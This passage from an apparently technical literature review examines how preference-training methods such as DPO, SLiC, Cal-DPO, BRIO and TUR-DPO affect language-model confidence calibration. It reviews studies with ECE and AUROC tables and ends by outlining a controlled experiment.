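Rank-calibration also distinguishes a harmless effect of reward scale from a harmful one. If the reference model is calibrated, training might multiply the odds of its preferred answer by the same factor on every question. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 would then become 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99. These are too high for new questions, where accuracy is still 60%, 70% and 90%, but their order is unchanged. Dividing the odds by the same factor would restore calibration.

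Real reward gaps differ from prompt to prompt, often for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as tone or length. For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.6, with a reward gap of 2, and its answer to another 0.8, with a gap of 0.5. The policy's confidences are then 0.92 and 0.87, so it is more confident in the answer that is less likely to be right, and no increasing rescaling can correct this because it would preserve their order.

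Huang and colleagues recommend histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of the answers in its bin and so can reverse the order where necessary. In their tests on GPT-3.5, this lowered the RCE of one uncertainty measure by 42% to 80%. Histogram binning requires answers already marked for correctness, on questions like the ones the model will face. Preference datasets don't usually contain such marks.

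## Measured confidence calibration after preference training

The invented cases show what preference training could do to a model's confidence if training reached its optimum. Measuring what it does in practice requires comparing a trained model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test for SLiC or Cal-DPO. The nearest evidence comes from BRIO, whose ranking loss is similar to SLiC's, and from DPO, which trains the same implicit reward as Cal-DPO without fixing its size.

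### BRIO: a ranking loss and confidence in single tokens

Liu and colleagues asked whether a model that ranks whole summaries better also has better-calibrated confidence in single tokens. They had the models summarize test articles, took each token's probability as the model's confidence in it, and compared those probabilities with how often the tokens were correct. A token counted as correct if it matched the reference summary when the two were aligned with tercom, a program that counts the edits needed to turn one text into another. Their model, BRIO, started from BART for the CNN and Daily Mail articles and from PEGASUS, a similar model, for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

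| Articles | Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | BART | 0.737 | 0.371 | 0.365 | 0.410 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | BRIO | 0.665 | 0.427 | 0.238 | 0.272 |
| XSum | PEGASUS | 0.699 | 0.469 | 0.230 | 0.237 |
| XSum | BRIO | 0.588 | 0.474 | 0.114 | 0.142 |

Before ranking training, both models' average token confidence exceeded their accuracy. Training reduced this gap by 0.127 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where confidence fell by 0.071 and accuracy rose by 0.056. On XSum, it reduced the gap by 0.117, of which 0.111 came from lower confidence.

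ECE is larger than the gap in every row because it also includes errors from bins where the models were underconfident. On XSum, the difference between ECE and the gap grew from 0.007 for PEGASUS to 0.029 for BRIO, so BRIO was more underconfident than PEGASUS on some tokens.

Confidence may have fallen because BRIO trains the model to give some probability to good summaries other than the reference, which leaves less for any one choice of word. Maximum-likelihood training treats the reference as the only correct summary, so an ideal model would give it all the probability. The baselines were overconfident even though they had been trained with label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for other tokens.

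The accuracy figures are harder to trust. For one football report, the reference summary credits Tammy Abraham with a "first-half double", while BART wrote that he "scored twice in the first half". Both are true, but "scored" and "twice" don't match the reference, so they count as errors. The measure can also miss real errors, since a summary that swapped the winner and the runner-up of a cycling race would match the reference in almost every word. An accuracy of 37% therefore doesn't mean that 63% of BART's tokens were mistakes that matter to a reader, and much of its apparent overconfidence may be confidence in acceptable paraphrases.

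This weakness also affects the improvement. BRIO learned from candidates ranked by ROUGE, so training pushed it towards the reference's words, which the calibration test counts as correct. Part of the 0.056 gain in accuracy on the CNN and Daily Mail articles therefore comes from training BRIO to match those words. The fall in confidence doesn't have this problem, but whether it is an improvement depends on the true accuracy, which nobody measured.

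BRIO shows that a ranking loss can lower confidence. It doesn't show that SLiC-HF would, because SLiC-HF uses human choices instead of ROUGE, and its margin is the same however much better the chosen response is.

### Why DPO might sharpen a model's answers

Xie and colleagues expect DPO to make models overconfident. They argue that SFT fits the probability of the response itself, whereas DPO fits only the probability that one response beats another.

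Suppose a model answers a group of questions it can't tell apart and gets 70% of them right. If SFT then trains it to label each of its own answers "Yes" (correct) or "No" (incorrect), the loss is lowest when it says "Yes" with probability 0.7, which is calibrated.

Under DPO, the correct label is the chosen response and the other label is the rejected one. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance that "Yes" wins is 0.7, so β times the change in the log-odds of "Yes" must equal ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. At the β of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used, the log-odds must rise by 17, which multiplies the odds by about 23 million. A model that started at even odds would end up almost certain of "Yes". The predicted chance that "Yes" wins would be perfectly calibrated, but the model's confidence in its answers would be 30 points too high. At β = 1, the same model would give "Yes" a probability of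 0.7.

### DPO on Qwen3-4B

To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same 35,000 examples with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each. DPO used the SFT labels as chosen responses. The rejected responses were random wrong labels for classification and self-evaluation questions, and empty strings for mathematics and trivia. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
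|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract claims that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both did much worse than SFT. Compared with the starting model, however, both lowered ECE, and AUROC got worse under DPO but was almost unchanged under GRPO. Xie and colleagues explain the lower ECE as a side effect of higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly certain of every answer has an ECE close to its error rate.

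The results for individual tasks support this explanation only in part. The table compares the starting model with the DPO model.

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | +4.8 | 0.149 → 0.105 | 0.817 → 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | +3.6 | 0.196 → 0.172 | 0.803 → 0.803 |
| AG News (topic labels) | +3.9 | 0.132 → 0.101 | 0.750 → 0.751 |
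| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | +9.7 | 0.182 → 0.100 | 0.809 → 0.850 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.3 | 0.069 → 0.047 | 0.773 → 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | −0.9 | 0.255 → 0.172 | 0.829 → 0.851 |
| TriviaQA with retrieved documents | −0.7 | 0.158 → 0.123 | 0.863 → 0.850 |

On the first four tasks, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, as the explanation predicts. On both versions of TriviaQA, ECE fell even though accuracy also fell slightly. Those two tasks account for more than a third of the average improvement in ECE.

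On TriviaQA without documents, average confidence fell from 0.72 in the starting model to 0.53 in the DPO model, almost exactly the DPO model's accuracy of 53%. But the DPO model's confidence was still close to all-or-nothing. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The starting model's average confidence was at least 0.977 in seven groups. The DPO model's was zero in four groups, where accuracy ranged from 14% to 27%, and 1.000 in five groups, where accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%.

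The fall in AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K. Without that task, the average is 0.812 for the starting model and 0.811 for the DPO model. GSM8K also has the lowest ECE of the seven tasks, so judged by ECE alone, confidence would look most reliable there, although it had become the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The empty-string pairs may have contributed, because training a model to prefer any solution over none doesn't teach it which solutions are correct.

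The choice of starting model limits how well the experiment can test whether DPO harms calibration. Qwen3 had already been through GRPO, and on the four classification tasks its average confidence was at least 0.989 in every group except the lowest, so DPO could hardly make it more confident. Running DPO on the SFT model, which had an ECE of 0.034, would have tested whether DPO damages good calibration, but the paper reports no such run.

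An application in the same paper shows why all-or-nothing confidence matters even when its average is about right. The system looked up documents for a trivia question only if the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% for the starting model, because few of its answers had a confidence between those values. For the SFT model, the share rose from under 2% to 84%. An operator could therefore use the threshold to trade lookups against accuracy with the SFT model, but had almost no control with the starting model.

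### Aligned models and their repair

In their paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues found ECEs between 14% and 20% on multiple-choice questions for four released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attribute this to preference collapse, which they say makes a model favour one option too strongly, whether or not it is right.

Their fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary supervised training on the correct answer letter, using 3,000 questions from three datasets. They also designed a penalty on ECE, but CFT worked about as well without it. The table shows ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets. The last column gives the share of UltraFeedback pairs in which a model assigns the chosen response a higher sequence likelihood than the rejected one.

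| Model | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after CFT | Chosen response more likely, before and after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Olmo 2-7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 74.9% → 75.9% |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 70.7% → 71.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 22.7% → 22.8% |

Xiao and colleagues included the last column to show that CFT preserved the benefits of preference training, but it also directly measures likelihood ranking. CFT cut ECE by 0.10 to 0.17 and changed ranking accuracy by less than two points, so in these models confidence could change a lot while the likelihoods of whole responses stayed in nearly the same order. Of the four models as released, Vicuna had the lowest ECE and by far the worst ranking accuracy, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.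 Response length may partly explain this, because the comparison uses likelihoods that aren't corrected for length, which penalises long responses.

Log loss on correct answers lowers an overconfident model's confidence whatever the cause, so the success of CFT doesn't confirm the collapse explanation. A direct test would check whether the models with the most lopsided preferences between responses are also the most overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but the paper doesn't include one.

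Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE. Much of the miscalibration was therefore uniform, with the models overconfident by roughly the same factor throughout. The rest varied between questions or answer letters. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unknown whether the models had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

CFT's lead over temperature scaling depends on the measure and the dataset. On classwise ECE, which measures calibration separately for each answer letter, temperature scaling did better for all four models on the original datasets. On a new dataset of school science questions, CFT had a much lower ECE for Olmo (0.023 against 0.116) and Mistral (0.042 against 0.099), while temperature scaling did slightly better for Llama and better by a wider margin for Vicuna.

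Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) continue this work on the same four models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset transfers poorly to others, and the results for Olmo and Mistral support this. Their method changes the model itself, using a loss that favours spread-out predictions as long as the model still fits the correct answers. They say overconfidence is the main calibration failure in aligned models.

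That generalisation depends partly on how the models were selected. Xiao and colleagues chose these four because each had gone through preference training and was poorly calibrated. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it doesn't fit clearly into one of the three training stages and partly because its calibration in their tests was decent. The range of 14% to 20% therefore can't be used to estimate the usual effect of preference training.

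Vicuna may also be misclassified. Xiao and colleagues list it as trained with RLHF, but they describe only fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which is supervised training. Without Vicuna, the ECEs of the aligned models range from 15.6% to 20.1%. Vicuna's result suggests that a model can become badly calibrated without any preference training.

### Cases with less harm

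If the official Llama-3.1-8B in those tests was the chat version, it is a preference-trained model with decent calibration. GLM-4-9B may be another, since Xie and colleagues note that nearly all modern language models finish their training with reinforcement learning. GLM-4-9B's average ECE was only 0.04 on their four classification tasks, but 0.21 on the three tasks where it judged its own written answers. A single calibration figure for the model would hide this gap, which is larger than most of the differences between training methods.

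Leng and colleagues found similar results with stated confidence. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE in most of their tests while raising its accuracy. The clearest evidence of harm is still Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, in which only the DPO version was not well calibrated. This comparison starts from a calibrated model, so it isolates the effect of DPO better than the Qwen3 experiment does, but it covers only one model family.

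### DPO and a model's own errors

Another way to measure confidence is to have a model check its own work. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems and then judge each of its answers as PASS or FAIL. They trained two versions with DPO (β = 0.1, data from 2,000 problems), one to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones and the other to prefer accurate verdicts over inaccurate ones. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

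| | Starting model | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the test | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Correct answers | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers marked FAIL | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) |
| Right answers marked FAIL | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

Both kinds of training made the model mark fewer of its right answers FAIL, which is an improvement, but also far fewer of its wrong ones. A verdict is a confidence score with two levels, so its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers marked FAIL and the share of right answers marked PASS. The AUROC was 0.77 for the starting model, 0.67 after training on solutions and 0.71 after training on verdicts. By this measure, DPO made the model worse at recognising its mistakes even when the training data consisted of accurate verdicts.

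The samples are small. The drop from 67.8% to 44.7% is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the 3.5-point gain in accuracy is about 1.3 standard errors and could well be noise. An ECE can't be computed from the verdicts, because PASS and FAIL come with no stated probability to compare with accuracy.

Nikazad and Ramanujan say that training on verdicts improves "verification calibration", citing the trained model's low false-alarm rate. Its FAIL verdicts did become more reliable, since 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 51% for the starting model. But it also let more than half of its errors pass. They suggest that preference training generally raises a model's confidence in its outputs, perhaps because the chosen responses in the data are always correct. They leave open whether DPO itself or their particular set-up causes the effect.

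### TUR-DPO: an ECE of the checkers' confidence

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, give the only comparison found here that includes an ECE for IPO, the loss whose finite reward gap most resembles Cal-DPO's. Their method splits each response into claims, builds a small graph of which claims support which, and gives less weight in the DPO loss to pairs with unstable graphs or doubtful claims. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

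| Training | ECE |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.112 |
| ORPO | 0.108 |
| SimPO | 0.106 |
| KTO | 0.104 |
| IPO | 0.102 |
| DPO | 0.101 |
| TUR-DPO | 0.087 |

Every method has a lower ECE than SFT, but these figures don't contradict the claim that preference training harms calibration, because they don't measure the models' own confidence. Abas and colleagues calculated ECE from the probabilities that a separate verifier assigns to the claims in an answer and from the confidence of a language model judge.

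This kind of ECE can fall even when the trained model's confidence has not changed. Suppose the verifier gives every claim a probability of 0.9. If 70% of the SFT model's claims are correct, the ECE is 0.2. If DPO raises that share to 80%, the ECE falls to 0.1, although the verifier is no better at judging claims and the model may be as overconfident as before.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper reports the same figures, 0.101 for DPO and 0.087 for TUR-DPO, for the average over all tasks and for school mathematics alone. The verifier also helped build the preference pairs and set their weights, so it is not an independent check. Abas and colleagues report that using a different verifier during training shifted calibration only slightly, and that they corrected the shift by temperature scaling. The 0.001 difference between IPO and DPO does not show whether a finite reward gap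 protects a model's own confidence.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the feature that defines reward-scale calibration or likelihood ranking while holding the rest of training fixed. The experiment that would do so needs a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, with its calibration measured first. A model such as Qwen3-4B, which starts out nearly certain of its answers, would hide most of the harm. From that one starting point, using the same preference pairs, the comparisons are these:

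| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Cal-DPO's full loss and the same loss without its squared terms | The effect of fixing the reward scale |
| The original SLiC hinge, on likelihoods, and the normalised hinge, on implicit rewards | The effect of ranking responses by likelihood |
| Each loss at β = 1 and β = 0.1, where it uses β | Whether confidence sharpens as β falls, as the formula for the best policy predicts |
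| Each trained model and the SFT model | Whether preference training changes calibration at all |

Standard DPO would be the wrong control for Cal-DPO because the two methods also differ in whether β multiplies the reward gap in the preference term.

The experiment would need to measure AUROC as well as ECE, because ECE can fall just because accuracy rises. Fitting a temperature on separate questions would show how much of any new calibration error comes from uniform sharpening, which is easy to correct. If ECE stayed high after that adjustment, the loss would have distorted confidence differently across questions.

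Different kinds of confidence need separate tests. Option probabilities on multiple-choice questions are the easiest to collect, but preference training mostly uses long written responses, and its effect on them may not carry over to the probability of a single letter. Sampling many answers to an open question and grouping them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues and Jin and colleagues do, measures something closer to what the model would tell a user. Stated confidence needs its own questions because a reward model or an annotator may prefer answers that sound sure, and Cal-DPO would push the likelihood of such an answer, including its confident wording, up towards a fixed target.

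At β = 0.1 with one vote per pair, the optima worked out earlier suggest that adding the scale term could leave a model less overconfident than the preference term alone would, but still much too confident. The preference term alone raises the odds of the preferred response over the other without limit, whereas the squared terms alone stop after multiplying those odds by about 22,000. Real training runs stop well before either optimum, however, and both responses in a pair may be correct, so the effect on questions of fact could be small in either direction.

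At 70% accuracy, a test of 2,000 questions measures accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point, so a difference of 0.01 in ECE would be hard to distinguish from noise in a single run. Li's study ran Cal-DPO and a normalised hinge five times each on a small model, which shows that repeated training runs are practical. Measuring the confidence of models like those on a few thousand questions would take little extra compute. Only the original SLiC hinge and a version of Cal-DPO without its squared terms would need further training runs.
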